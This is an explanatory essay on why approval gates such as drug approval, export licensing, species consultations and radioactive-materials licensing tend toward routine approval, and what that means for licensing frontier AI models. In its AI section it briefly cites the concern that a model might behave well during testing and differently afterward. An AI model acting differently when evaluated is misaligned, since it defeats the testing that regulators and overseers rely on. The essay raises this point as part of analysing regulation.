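# Why case-by-case approval gates drift toward routine approval, and what this means for licensing frontier AI models

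## What an approval gate is and how it decides

An approval gate bars an activity until a named decision-maker allows it. Governments use such gates for new medicines, exports of missile parts, private satellites and construction in wetlands. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some AI executives have discussed adding one for the most capable AI models. Existing gates are relevant to that idea because many of them approve almost everyone who applies, even though the legal test is demanding.

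Lawyers usually call the approval a gate grants a permit or a license. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as an administrative agency's discretionary grant of permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. Under their definition, the statute must authorize the grant and courts must be able to review it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted nearly the same wording in *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015) and added that it does not matter what an agency calls its permits. Because the grant is discretionary, two reviewers with the same rule and the same file can reach different answers, and so can one office at two different times.

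### One application, from filing to appeal

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, so whoever wants to sell one must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which administers the section. A company with a new migraine tablet, for example, must submit full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, along with the tablet's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label, so the FDA judges a file that the applicant put together.

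Under *Filing an NDA and receiving an ANDA* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, FDA staff have 60 days to decide whether a new drug application (NDA) is complete enough to review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of sensitive goods, can also turn away incomplete applications. Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, if the bureau cannot get crucial missing information, it returns the application without action, neither approving nor denying it. If the exporter reapplies, the review period starts over.

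Once the tablet's file is complete, reviewers compare it with the stated threshold, the level of risk at which the written rule requires them to refuse. The company's tests must show that the drug is safe under the conditions on its label. The company must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. This usually means adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, although officials may accept a single trial if other evidence confirms it.

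Suppose the company's trials show that the tablet relieves migraine, but a few patients developed signs of liver damage, and the trials were too small to establish whether the tablet was the cause. What happens next depends on who carries the burden of proof. Here the company does, so officials do not have to prove that the tablet harms anyone. They must refuse approval if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe" or if there is too little information to tell.

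By contrast, when a company applies to license a private Earth-observation satellite, the Secretary of Commerce presumes that it will comply with the law unless there is "specific, credible evidence to the contrary," under the Code of Federal Regulations' *License grant or denial* rule. Doubt alone, which would be enough to reject the tablet, is not enough to deny a satellite license.

Both rules settle what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A gate's default also includes what happens when nobody decides. The FDA has 180 days from filing, or longer if the company agrees, to approve the tablet or offer the company a hearing. Approval is not automatic if the FDA misses that deadline, so the ban on sales continues. The company will already have passed a gate with the opposite default. To start testing the tablet on people, it had to submit safety information and wait 30 days. The trial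 could then begin unless officials ordered a halt, so an overworked office delays sales but not trials.

In US export licensing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent on certain steps, such as checks on the foreign buyer or negotiations over changes. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application. A department that fails to send a recommendation with reasons within 30 days counts as having no objection.

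Reviewers can also grant conditional approval, which is permission subject to changes or safeguards. The FDA could approve the tablet with a liver warning on the label and require a larger study once the tablet is on sale. Exporters also negotiate over conditions. When BIS intends to refuse a license, it must tell the exporter which modifications, if any, would allow it to reconsider, and the exporter then has 20 days to respond.

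If the FDA refuses the tablet after a hearing, the company has 60 days to appeal to a federal court. The appeal provision in the U.S. Code covers orders that refuse or withdraw approval, and only the applicant may use it. A patient group that thought an approval was a mistake would have to find another route. For exports, BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* is worded more broadly and lets any person "directly and adversely affected" appeal within 45 days, though that phrase fits a disappointed exporter more easily than someone worried about where the goods will end up.

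### Four kinds of gate

Biber and Ruhl place permits on a spectrum between exemptions, where nobody needs permission, and prohibitions, where nobody can get it.

The general permit, which covers a whole class of activity in advance, is the closest to an exemption. The agency does its analysis once and publishes conditions. Anyone who meets them may proceed unless the agency steps in, sometimes without notifying it. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses general permits for many projects that fill wetlands.

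Under case-by-case review, the activity is unlawful until the agency approves it, and reviewers judge each application on its own facts, with no stated presumption for or against approval. This is more burdensome for everyone than a general permit. Biber and Ruhl recommend individual review where potential harm is high and varies widely between instances, and general permits where harm is low and instances are similar. For cases in between, they suggest hybrids, such as a general permit that requires advance notice.

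Under a presumption of denial, the reviewer still considers each case individually but refuses unless the applicant shows why it deserves a license. The best-known example is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement among governments to limit the spread of missiles. The MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* call for governments to consider every transfer case by case, but with "a strong presumption to deny" for the most sensitive items, known as Category I. A government may approve a Category I transfer only on rare occasions, and it must first obtain binding assurances from the recipient government and take responsibility for how the item is used.

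The same guidelines contain something close to the fourth kind of gate, a flat ban with exceptions. Until further notice, governments are not to authorize any transfer of Category I production facilities. When such a ban has exceptions, the rule-makers list them in advance, and the official only has to check whether a case is on the list.

A presumption differs from a ban because it guides officials' discretion without removing it, though this difference is easy to lose in practice. The MTCR text leaves each transfer to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. In the United States, a House committee complained that officials were approving too many exports to companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that face special license requirements. According to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a summary of the committee's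 report, the committee wanted a presumption of denial to mean refusal "in essentially every instance," so it evidently did not think the phrase already worked that way.

The type of gate also does not determine how hard it is to pass. ACUS notes that individual permits can be lenient or can demand so much that they resemble prohibitions. A case-by-case gate that approves nearly everyone works like a general permit but requires more paperwork.

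### High approval rates and drift

Approval gates with a strict written test often approve more than 90 percent of applications. Why do almost all applications pass a strict test?

A high approval rate can have innocent explanations. People who expect a refusal may not apply, so reviewers see mostly good applications (a selection effect). Reviewers may also fix weak applications by attaching conditions. But reviewers may instead be approving things the written test should exclude, which would make the effective threshold, the level of risk at which they actually refuse, higher than the stated one. We can't tell from the approval rate alone which of these is happening.

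Drift means that the effective threshold moves away from the stated one over time, which is different from a high approval rate. Suppose reviewers could score every application's risk from 0 to 100, and the law required them to refuse anything above 30. At one gate, 95 of every 100 applications score 30 or less each year, and reviewers approve exactly those 95. The approval rate is very high, but there is no drift. At a second gate, 80 of the first year's 100 applications score 30 or less, and reviewers approve those 80. Ten years later, applicants have become bolder and only 60 of 100 applications score 30 or less, but reviewers still approve 80 because they now accept scores up to 50. The effective threshold has risen from 30 to 50, although the approval rate is the same.

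A third gate might accept scores up to 50 from the day it opens. That gate is lax, but it has not drifted. Laxity from the start points to a fault in the law or the original setup, which a careful designer of a new gate could avoid. Drift would mean that a gate can work properly at first and still fail years later.

### The proposal to license frontier AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that such models use more computing power in training than any before them and may pose risks to national security, for example by helping people build cyber or biological weapons. Early rules used training computation as a proxy for risk, with 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as a common cutoff. This measure is crude, but developers often discover what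 a model can do only after training it.

The idea of a gate for such models dates back at least to proposals for an "FDA for algorithms" in the 2010s. It reached a wide audience in 2023. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recounts a congressional hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for regulation that rewards safety, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for "an FDA-like regulatory regime." The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, then proposed licensing under the motto "safe before sale." Libertarian writers objected almost at once. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included licenses for advanced models.

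The main argument for licensing was that liability law acts after someone has suffered harm, and supporters feared harms too severe to wait for, as Smith (2024) explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. They disagreed about which stage should require approval. Smith describes possible licenses for the data center, for training and for release to users, and warns that a gate at release alone would miss some dangers, such as the theft of a model during training. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes one gate before large-scale training and another before deployment.

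*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), the most careful look at the comparison with medicines, defines approval regulation as requiring a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and using the resulting data to decide whether it may take that step. This combines two common kinds of rule, required testing and limits on market entry, and each strengthens the other. Because the regulator can refuse approval based on the results, firms test more than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's methods more closely. Drug companies have a further reason to behave well, since most of their future profit depends on products that the same regulator has yet to approve.

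Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval gates work for medicines because of conditions that frontier AI may not meet. A drug is a particular molecule, but an AI model can change after release, when other companies adjust it or build it into larger systems, and it is hard to decide which changes create a new product. Those companies may also know too little about the original model to test it well. An unreleased model can still be stolen and used, whereas an abandoned drug does little harm.

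Testing is a bigger problem. Drug reviewers mostly know what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have large samples from which to estimate how often it does. With AI, it may be impossible to estimate how likely the harms are, and some may be harms that nobody has imagined. The usual method in 2024 was red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behavior. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also say a model might behave well during testing and differently afterward. If they are right, the evidence at an AI gate would usually be inconclusive, and the default would decide far more cases than it does for drugs.

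To enforce its rules, a regulator also has to know that a model exists and that the developer ran the tests. Even drug regulators struggle with follow-up. Carpenter and Ezell cite a finding that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised post-approval studies five years after the drugs came to market. AI developers disclose much less than drug companies or banks do, and they could move to countries with weaker rules. Such moves would matter more for AI than for medicines, since the risks may spread across borders. However, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center operators can probably detect it, which helps the regulator.

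Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not consider either permanent. The US drug law of 1906 contained no veto over new medicines. Review before sale came only in the 1930s, after advances in pharmacology and several crises, and the requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. They suggest that regulators could use lighter rules for AI, such as duties to register models and report incidents, to learn how to run a stricter regime later. They acknowledge that if the worst risks materialize before then, there may be no easy way back.

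## What an approval rate can and cannot show

Suppose companies are planning 1,000 projects, 700 safe and 300 harmful, and each company knows which kind it has. Every project needs approval to go ahead. Consider two possible gates that differ only in how reviewers treat the harmful applications. At both, reviewers approve 98 percent of the safe ones.

At the strict gate, reviewers stop 90 percent of harmful applications, so only 20 of the 300 companies with harmful projects apply. The rest decide that applying is a waste of money. At the lax gate, reviewers stop 10 percent of harmful applications, so all 300 apply.

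| | Strict gate | Lax gate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe applications | 700 | 700 |
| Harmful applications | 20 | 300 |
| Safe projects approved | 686 | 686 |
| Harmful projects approved | 2 | 270 |
| Total approved | 688 of 720 | 956 of 1,000 |
| Approval rate | 95.6% | 95.6% |

The approval rates are identical, but the lax gate lets through 135 times as many harmful projects.

The selection effect arises because companies weigh the cost of applying against the expected gain. If a project is worth V to the company, an application costs c, and the chance of approval is p, applying makes sense only when p × V is greater than c. For a harmful project, p is 0.1 at the strict gate and 0.9 at the lax one, so the company is deterred if applying costs more than a tenth of the project's value at the strict gate, but only if it costs more than nine-tenths at the lax gate.

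The same calculation can raise an approval rate even when reviewers have not changed. In the strict gate's first year, companies may not know how strict it is. If all 300 harmful projects apply, reviewers approve 30 of them and the overall approval rate is 71.6 percent. Once companies learn their chances, the rate climbs to 95.6 percent. An outsider might mistake this rise for drift, although the effective threshold has not changed.

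This depends on applicants knowing that their projects are harmful. An exporter usually knows a good deal about its customer. But a company that doesn't know its product has a hidden defect would still apply, and a strict gate would block the application. The less applicants know about their own risks, the less a selection effect can explain a very high approval rate.

### How counting changes the figure

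Even for a single gate, the approval rate depends on which applications are counted. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated the rate in two ways for US applications to export goods, software and technology to China from 2018 to 2022. BIS approved about 93 percent of the applications that it either approved or denied. When CSET also counted applications returned without action, the rate fell to 73 percent. These rates imply that out of every 100 applications, BIS approved 73, denied about 6 and returned about 21.

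Neither figure is right in every case. If an exporter gives up after BIS returns its application, the gate has stopped the export, and leaving that application out makes the gate look too lenient. But if the exporter adds the missing information, reapplies and succeeds, the same export appears in the data as one return and one approval, and counting the return makes the gate look too strict. An analyst would have to follow each proposed export to its final outcome to resolve this, which application totals do not allow.

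An overall approval rate also gives trivial and important applications the same weight. BIS does not publish a breakdown of its decisions by how sensitive the goods are, so quick approvals of ordinary items can hide frequent refusals of dangerous ones. Measuring by value can also give a different result. In a follow-up, CSET found that the China license applications BIS denied in fiscal year 2021 were worth more in total than those it approved, even though it approved far more applications.

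An approval rate also doesn't show how many approvals came with changes or conditions. The best-known dispute about this concerns the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether the government may carry out surveillance in intelligence and terrorism cases. From 1979 through 2012 the court refused only 11 of more than 33,900 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that this count left out the changes the court had obtained. Over three months that year, 24.4 percent of the matters before it were substantively changed after the court asked questions or took other action.

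The federal courts now report such changes every year. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications. It granted 1,147 without changes, modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 in full. The approval rate was 98 percent if every order that allowed some surveillance counts as an approval, and 71 percent if only unmodified orders do. However, the totals do not show whether a typical modification protected anyone, because halving the length of a wiretap and adding a minor reporting duty both count as modifications.

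### Endangered species: from 350 adverse findings to 2

A long enough record should show whether refusals become rarer. The best such record comes from the US Endangered Species Act. Section 7 requires federal agencies to ensure that whatever they fund, authorize or carry out is not likely to jeopardize the survival of a protected species or damage its critical habitat. This covers many private projects, since a pipeline or a dam often needs a federal permit.

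The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA) Section 7 Consultation and Infrastructure Projects* (2021) describes the procedure. An agency whose project may affect a protected species consults the Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) or, for marine species and fish that migrate between rivers and the sea, the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS). If both sides agree informally that harm is unlikely, the consultation ends. Otherwise they usually begin a formal consultation, which ends with a written opinion on whether the project would jeopardize the species. If the service finds that it would, it must suggest any workable alternative that would avoid this, so an adverse finding is often closer to a conditional approval than to a refusal.

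In *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, Malcom and Li (2015) examined 88,290 consultations from January 2008 to April 2015 in the FWS's own database and counted two adverse findings. Malcom and Li worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group. Its president at the time, Clark (2016), compared their result with two earlier counts.

| FWS consultations | Number | Adverse findings | Share | Projects stopped |
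|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1981 | 10,762 | 173 | 1 in 62 | 2 |
| 1987–1991 | 73,560 | 350 | 1 in 210 | 18 |
| 2008–April 2015 | 88,290 | 2 | 1 in 44,145 | 0 |

At the 1987–1991 rate, the FWS would have made about 420 adverse findings in the latest period.

The middle row needs some care. Common Dreams (2015), quoting the *Guardian*, called it "a tally from 1991," which sounds like a single year. Clark dates the consultations to 1987 through 1991 but does not say who counted them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, separately reviewed the same five years. GAO's *Endangered Species Act* (1992) found that the two wildlife agencies did not find jeopardy in almost 90 percent of their consultations. They therefore found it in more than 10 percent, compared with less than half of 1 percent in Clark's figures.

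The most likely explanation is that GAO counted only formal consultations, while the 73,560 also include informal ones, which end early because nobody expects harm. If so, the comparable figure for the later period is 2 adverse findings in 6,829 formal consultations, or 0.03 percent. Adverse findings became at least 200 times rarer whether or not informal consultations are counted, so a difference in counting probably does not explain the fall.

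Neither of the two recent findings stopped a project. According to HeraldNet's *This study just undermined a huge myth about the Endangered Species Act*, the FWS thought a Forest Service plan to drop fire retardant on national forests would jeopardize 45 species or damage their habitat. A court rejected that decision in 2011, and a revised consultation found no such problem. The other finding concerned the delta smelt, a small fish, and the project went ahead with minor concessions.

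#### Earlier negotiation or weaker enforcement?

Li offered three possible explanations and thought all of them had probably played a part. Federal agencies may have learned to design less harmful projects. The wildlife agencies may have become better at negotiating changes before a formal finding was needed. The wildlife agencies may also have become less strict, perhaps because of budget cuts or political pressure, and only this third explanation describes drift.

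There is some evidence for earlier negotiation. GAO's *Endangered Species Act* (2008) describes a practice called "streamlining," in which biologists from several agencies try to agree on a project before formal consultation begins. A dam operator might agree at that stage to leave more water in a river for spawning fish. The fish would get the same protection as under an adverse finding with an alternative, but the database would record no adverse finding.

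Evidence for weaker enforcement comes mostly from people who worked in the system. Rob Marshall, an FWS biologist who had worked on protecting a southwestern songbird, told High Country News that the disputes of the mid-1990s "precipitated the end of jeopardy opinions," but one biologist's recollection cannot show how the whole agency behaved. Clark raised as open questions whether the FWS was so short of staff that it could give projects only a cursory look, or was discouraging its biologists from issuing adverse findings.

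The timing fits both explanations. If political conflict discouraged adverse findings, biologists had reason to settle earlier and to accept weaker protections. A count of final outcomes can't separate the two explanations. Someone would need to compare the first version of each project with the version that went ahead, and check whether the changes were enough to protect the species. *Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms* (Owen 2012) came closer to this comparison by combining a database of more than 4,000 written opinions with interviews of agency staff.

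Malcom and Li also argued that their data contradicted claims that consultation holds up development, since it had stopped no projects and the median formal consultation took only 62 days. Weiland, Glen and colleagues (2016), a group of lawyers, replied in the same journal with *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations*, arguing that the figures did not show economic impact. *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7 Consultation Described in PNAS Articles*, a summary from Nossaman, a law firm whose attorneys helped write the reply, reports that they accepted the counts but rejected both measures as proxies for regulatory burden. The FWS decides when a formal consultation begins, so a short one may follow a long period of bargaining. Nobody had collected data on what applicants spent or gave up.

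Both sides had an interest in the answer, since Malcom and Li worked for an advocacy group and Weiland has represented utilities, corporations and trade associations. But the lawyers' objection is sound, and it also weakens the case for drift. If projects can bear heavy burdens before anyone records a decision, they can also improve before then. The near-absence of adverse findings is therefore poor evidence that the gate imposes little burden or provides little protection.

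#### The marine agency's record

*Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection*, published in 2019, examined 24,893 consultations that NMFS conducted under the same law from 2000 through 2017. NMFS found jeopardy in about 0.3 percent of them, more than 100 times the FWS rate for 2008 to 2015.

The study also compared each federal agency's prediction about its own project with NMFS's conclusion. The two disagreed in more than a fifth of consultations. In 71 percent of those disagreements, the proposing agency had underestimated the harm (Defenders of Wildlife, 2019). In 22 cases, NMFS concluded that the project would threaten the existence of a species.

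Applicants who misjudge their own projects this often cannot reliably screen out the harmful ones before review, so a careful reviewer should keep finding some. That makes it harder to attribute the FWS's two findings to better project design alone. Still, the FWS and NMFS deal with different species and industries, so differences between their projects may explain some of the gap.

### Evidence that escapes the selection effect

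Harm after approval is one kind of evidence that depends less on who chooses to apply. In the example of the 1,000 projects, the approval rates don't show the difference between the gates, but anyone who checked the approved projects some years later would find that 0.3 percent of the strict gate's approvals were harmful, compared with 28 percent of the lax gate's.

Someone has to check for harm, which may be slow to appear or hard to trace to one decision. The NMFS study could not evaluate whether consultation had improved the condition of any species. A record without harm is also weak evidence when there are few approvals. If a gate has approved n projects and none has caused harm, the true rate of harmful approvals could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This upper limit is 0.4 percent for 688 approvals and about 14 percent for 20, which might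 be several years' work at a gate for frontier AI models. Evidence of a catastrophic harm would arrive too late to be of use.

Another approach is to compare reviewers who receive similar cases. If an office assigns applications in rotation, each reviewer gets roughly the same mix of safe and harmful ones. If one reviewer then approves 95 percent and another approves 80 percent, the applications cannot explain the difference, so at least one reviewer is not applying the stated threshold. The comparison does not show which one, and it cannot detect a problem if every reviewer is equally lax. It also fails if the cases differ. *Same law, diverging practice* compares consultations at the FWS and NMFS, but a difference between the agencies may partly reflect the different projects they review.

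A planted test avoids most of these problems. Investigators submit an application that they know should be refused and see whether it is approved. Deterrence cannot keep the bad application away because the investigators submit it themselves, and a wrong decision is easy to recognize because they already know the right one. GAO has run several such tests.

### GAO's tests of radioactive-materials licensing

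Hospitals, factories and construction companies use small radioactive sources sealed inside machines. Terrorists could use the same material in a "dirty bomb," which spreads radioactivity with explosives, so buyers need a license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues these licenses in some states and has delegated this authority to the state government in the others, known as agreement states.

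GAO warned in 2003 that the licensing system was vulnerable, and the NRC responded with new guidance. To test whether the changes worked, GAO investigators created two fictitious companies, one under the NRC's jurisdiction and one in an agreement state. In February 2007 they mailed almost identical applications to the two regulators. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes the results.

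Nine days after the mailing, an NRC examiner called about deficiencies in the application. One was a missing certification that the company would return its machines to its office before moving them to a new construction site. The company had no office or construction sites, but the investigators faxed the certification. The NRC approved the application four days after the investigators' last correction. The process took about four weeks, and nobody had to leave GAO's office in Washington except for a trip to pick up and send mail.

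The NRC's guidance listed 12 checks that could have exposed the company, such as searching for it online, but examiners did not have to do them if they saw no reason for suspicion. Staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee later criticized this as an apparent "good-faith presumption" throughout the licensing process, a default in the applicant's favor that was not openly stated in any rule.

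The investigators then altered the license so that it seemed to allow unlimited purchases. Two suppliers offered to sell them machines, and one offered twice as many as they had asked for, with a volume discount. GAO did not buy any, but together the machines would have contained enough material to reach category 3, the least dangerous of the three categories that count as dangerous on the five-category international scale.

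In the agreement state, the examiner also called about deficiencies but added that she would visit the company before granting a license. Site visits were routine in that state, and the prospect of one led the investigators to withdraw their fraudulent application. The state's records would list it as a withdrawal, so an approval rate that left out withdrawals would not reflect that the state's process had stopped it.

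When GAO revealed the test, the NRC suspended its licensing program until it could decide what to fix. It later made site visits standard for unknown applicants and told reviewers to stop presuming good faith.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a harder test that the agency ran in 2015. Investigators created three companies, one in an NRC state and two in agreement states, and this time they rented premises. They left the premises empty so that a careful site visit would expose each company as fake. Each application was for a category 3 source only slightly below the threshold for the more dangerous category 2.

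The NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* confirms that the NRC regional office and one of the states did not issue a license. One of these regulators asked detailed questions about the business, requested documents the investigators were unable to produce, and could not verify the safety officer's invented work history. The other wanted to see the safety equipment in place before granting a license.

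The remaining state approved the application it received, and the official handed over the license at the end of the site visit. GAO reported that this official had accepted the company's promises to build facilities, hire staff and install secure storage once it had the license. The state investigated and found that the reviewer had not followed all of its procedures. Investigators used the license and an altered copy to get two vendors to agree to sell them sources that together would have reached category 2.

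The state issued the license even though its application form was longer and more detailed than those of the other two regulators. Its latest official performance review had been satisfactory in every area, while one of the regulators that turned the investigators away had recently been under special oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. Someone judging the three regulators by their forms and performance reviews could easily have misjudged which was weakest.

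The two rounds also allow a rough comparison over time. GAO stressed that the results were similar, since in both rounds it got a license and used it to arrange larger purchases. But the NRC's own reviewers approved a license in 2007 and did not grant one in 2015, even though GAO had made its companies look more genuine. One test in each period is weak evidence, but it suggests that the NRC became stricter after its failure became public.

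A strict license review also achieves little if sellers do not check licenses. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged licenses instead of applying for them, paid two vendors for radioactive material, and refused the shipments at delivery. As of March 2026, the NRC still had not adopted GAO's ten-year-old recommendation to require sellers to confirm category 3 licenses with the regulator.

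### GAO's test of research ethics boards

Before researchers can test a new medical device on people in the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve the plan. The board must find the risks reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Many boards belong to universities, but some are independent companies, and a device maker can choose among them.

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators made up a device company and an implant to help women heal after surgery. The plan was vague, and the implant was untested and matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices. Investigators also forged a medical license and a résumé for their lead researcher. They sent the plan to three independent boards.

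One board approved it by seven votes to none. In its minutes, the board called the device "probably very safe," and the only change it required was a consent form readable at a fifth-grade level. The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board took this to mean it did not need to assess the risk, although a quick search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance.

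The other two boards asked for so much more information, including the results of the supposed animal tests, that the investigators gave up. The manager of one worried that the device could cause serious infections. A member of the other, who claimed 15 years' experience there, called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." Both boards recognized that the plan was dangerous, but none of the three questioned the forged medical license or the résumé.

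All three boards received the same plan, so the test also shows that their effective thresholds were far apart. It is much weaker evidence about ethics boards in general. With one approval out of three, the true share of boards that would approve a bad plan could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. GAO had also picked boards with lighter initial paperwork. But a company with something to hide might well choose the same way, and it would need only one approval.

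GAO investigators also set up a fake board with no medical expertise and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real research company sent it a plan to add a clinic to an ongoing trial involving invasive surgery, and five other companies inquired. Investigators then named the fake board in an application to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for an assurance, which a research organization needs before it can receive federal funding for studies on people. HHS approved the application. The law required HHS to consider whether the board was adequate, but officials said they did not check whether the information in such applications was true.

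Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs, had approved the implant. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reports that after the test, the FDA determined that Coast had broken several rules, and Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies under the FDA's authority. It soon closed. Until then it had looked like an established reviewer. It had approved studies of experimental drugs for major pharmaceutical companies, and HHS listed it as the board for more than 70 research assurances.

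## Why refusing costs a reviewer more than approving

Coast IRB closed because its approval of a fake implant became public. If a real company had submitted the same plan, any injuries would have come well after an approval, and patients might never have connected them to the board's vote. A refusal would have upset a paying client immediately.

A little algebra shows how far the burdens of refusing can shift a reviewer's effective threshold for refusing a project. Suppose the reviewer thinks a project has probability p of being harmful. Approving a harmful project brings the reviewer blame, h. Refusing a safe one brings complaints, b. Any refusal, right or wrong, also adds a fixed amount of work, c, because the reviewer must write reasons, get a senior official to sign and perhaps defend an appeal.

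Approving therefore has an expected cost of p × h, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × b + c. The reviewer is better off refusing when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

p > (b + c) / (h + b)

Suppose a harmful approval causes society a loss of 100, a mistaken refusal causes a loss of 5, and the paperwork causes almost none. A reviewer who bore these losses in full would refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeded 5/105, or about 5 percent. Assume the written rule sets the same threshold. But in practice, people may trace harm back to the reviewer only one time in ten, which cuts the reviewer's expected loss for a harmful approval from 100 to 10.

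| Reviewer's situation | h | b | c | Refuses above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears society's costs | 100 | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| Refusals also take work | 100 | 5 | 2 | 7% |
| One harm in ten traced to the reviewer | 10 | 5 | 0 | 33% |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 2 | 47% |

The written rule is the same in every row, but in the last row the reviewer approves projects that have an almost even chance of being harmful. Most of the change comes from how seldom the reviewer is blamed for harm. If people traced only one harm in fifty to the reviewer, h would be 2, and the reviewer would gain nothing by refusing even a project certain to do harm.

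The formula leaves out the reviewer's conscience, which would move the threshold back toward 5 percent. It also assumes that companies with harmful projects don't complain when they are refused. If they complain as much as other companies, the threshold becomes (b + c)/h, which is 70 percent in the last row.

### Complaints and paperwork

Applicants know what they lost when they are refused, and they often have a legal way to object. Only the applicant can use the drug law's appeal provision, for example. The people a bad approval would hurt usually don't know it until it is too late. Even when they do, each may have too little at stake to organize. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, suggests that consumer and environmental groups struggle to form for this reason, which leaves a company's complaints unopposed.

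Refusals also tend to take more work. In export licensing, a department can consent by staying silent but must give reasons if it objects, and the FDA must offer a company a hearing only when it plans to refuse. The difference is smaller in formal endangered-species consultations, which end in a written opinion either way.

### Industry influence

A better-known explanation for lenient regulators is capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. The economist George Stigler set out the most influential version in 1971. He argued that companies get the rules they want because they have a lot to gain from regulation and can organize easily, and that regulators get something in return. In the formula, a reward for approving works like an increase in c, since the reviewer gives up the reward by refusing. A reward worth 3 would raise the threshold in the last row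 of the table from 47 to 67 percent.

Capture doesn't necessarily make approval easier for everyone. Established companies may want quick approvals for themselves and slow ones for newcomers, and Stigler's theory was largely about such barriers to entry. The theory also doesn't easily explain why some regulated industries lost their protection. Moot, a lawyer who represents electric utilities, describes in *Economic Theories of Regulation* (2004) how the deregulation of US airlines, trucking, banking and other industries surprised social scientists and made them less pessimistic about government.

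Approval times alone can't show whether companies have captured a regulator. Large, established drug companies get faster approvals, but *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of a regulator that no company controls. The modeled regulator knows more about companies that apply often, so it needs less time to decide, even when a familiar company has a below-average safety record. It also approves the first drug for a disease faster than later ones, because patients with no treatment press harder for it.

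### Leaver's model of regulators who avoid complaints

In Leaver's explanation, regulators want to make good decisions but also to look competent. Neither bribes nor promises of a job are involved. She calls the resulting behavior "minimal squawk," a phrase the economist George Hilton coined in 1972 for regulators who placate companies in the hope of working for them later.

Her example is a state commission that regulates electricity prices. If a power company's costs have fallen, the commission should open a review and cut the company's prices. Otherwise it should leave prices alone. The company knows its own costs, but commissioners have only imperfect evidence, and some read it better than others. The company makes it known that it will publicize any mistake that hurts it and keep quiet about mistakes in its favor.

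Suppose half of commissioners are able and read the evidence correctly 90 percent of the time, while the rest do so 60 percent of the time. If all of them act on their evidence, outsiders will put the chance that the commissioner is able at 60 percent after a justified review and 20 percent after an unjustified one. If the commission does nothing, outsiders learn nothing and their estimate stays at 50 percent.

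A less able commissioner who thinks a review is justified will be right 60 percent of the time. Opening one therefore brings an expected reputation of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20, or 44 percent, compared with 50 percent for doing nothing, so the less able commissioner is better off doing nothing. The same calculation gives an able commissioner 56 percent, which makes opening the review the better choice.

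Less able commissioners can't be generous every time, though. If they were, outsiders would conclude that any tough commissioner was able, and the less able would start opening reviews to look able. In equilibrium, they sometimes follow their evidence and sometimes ignore it. Generous decisions are too common overall, and they become more common as commissioners care more about their reputations.

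To test the model, Leaver used differences in commissioners' term lengths. A commissioner with a longer term is further from the next job, and so has less reason to worry about looking bad. If her model is right, longer terms should lead to more reviews when costs are falling. Capture theory implies fewer reviews, because the company and the commissioner have more time to build a corrupt relationship.

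Her data covered 99 electric companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. In the five states that changed the length of terms, the average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8, and the share of companies facing a new review in a given year fell from 64 percent to 5 percent. In the 24 states that kept terms of six years or more, that share fell only from 57 percent to 25 percent.

After adjusting for other differences, Leaver estimated that lengthening terms from five to six years raised the yearly chance of a review by about 6 percentage points. The increase was 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. An extra year also went with household prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, or $6 a year for a home that uses 9,000 kilowatt-hours. (Leaver's own figure of about $20 assumes more than three times as much electricity.)

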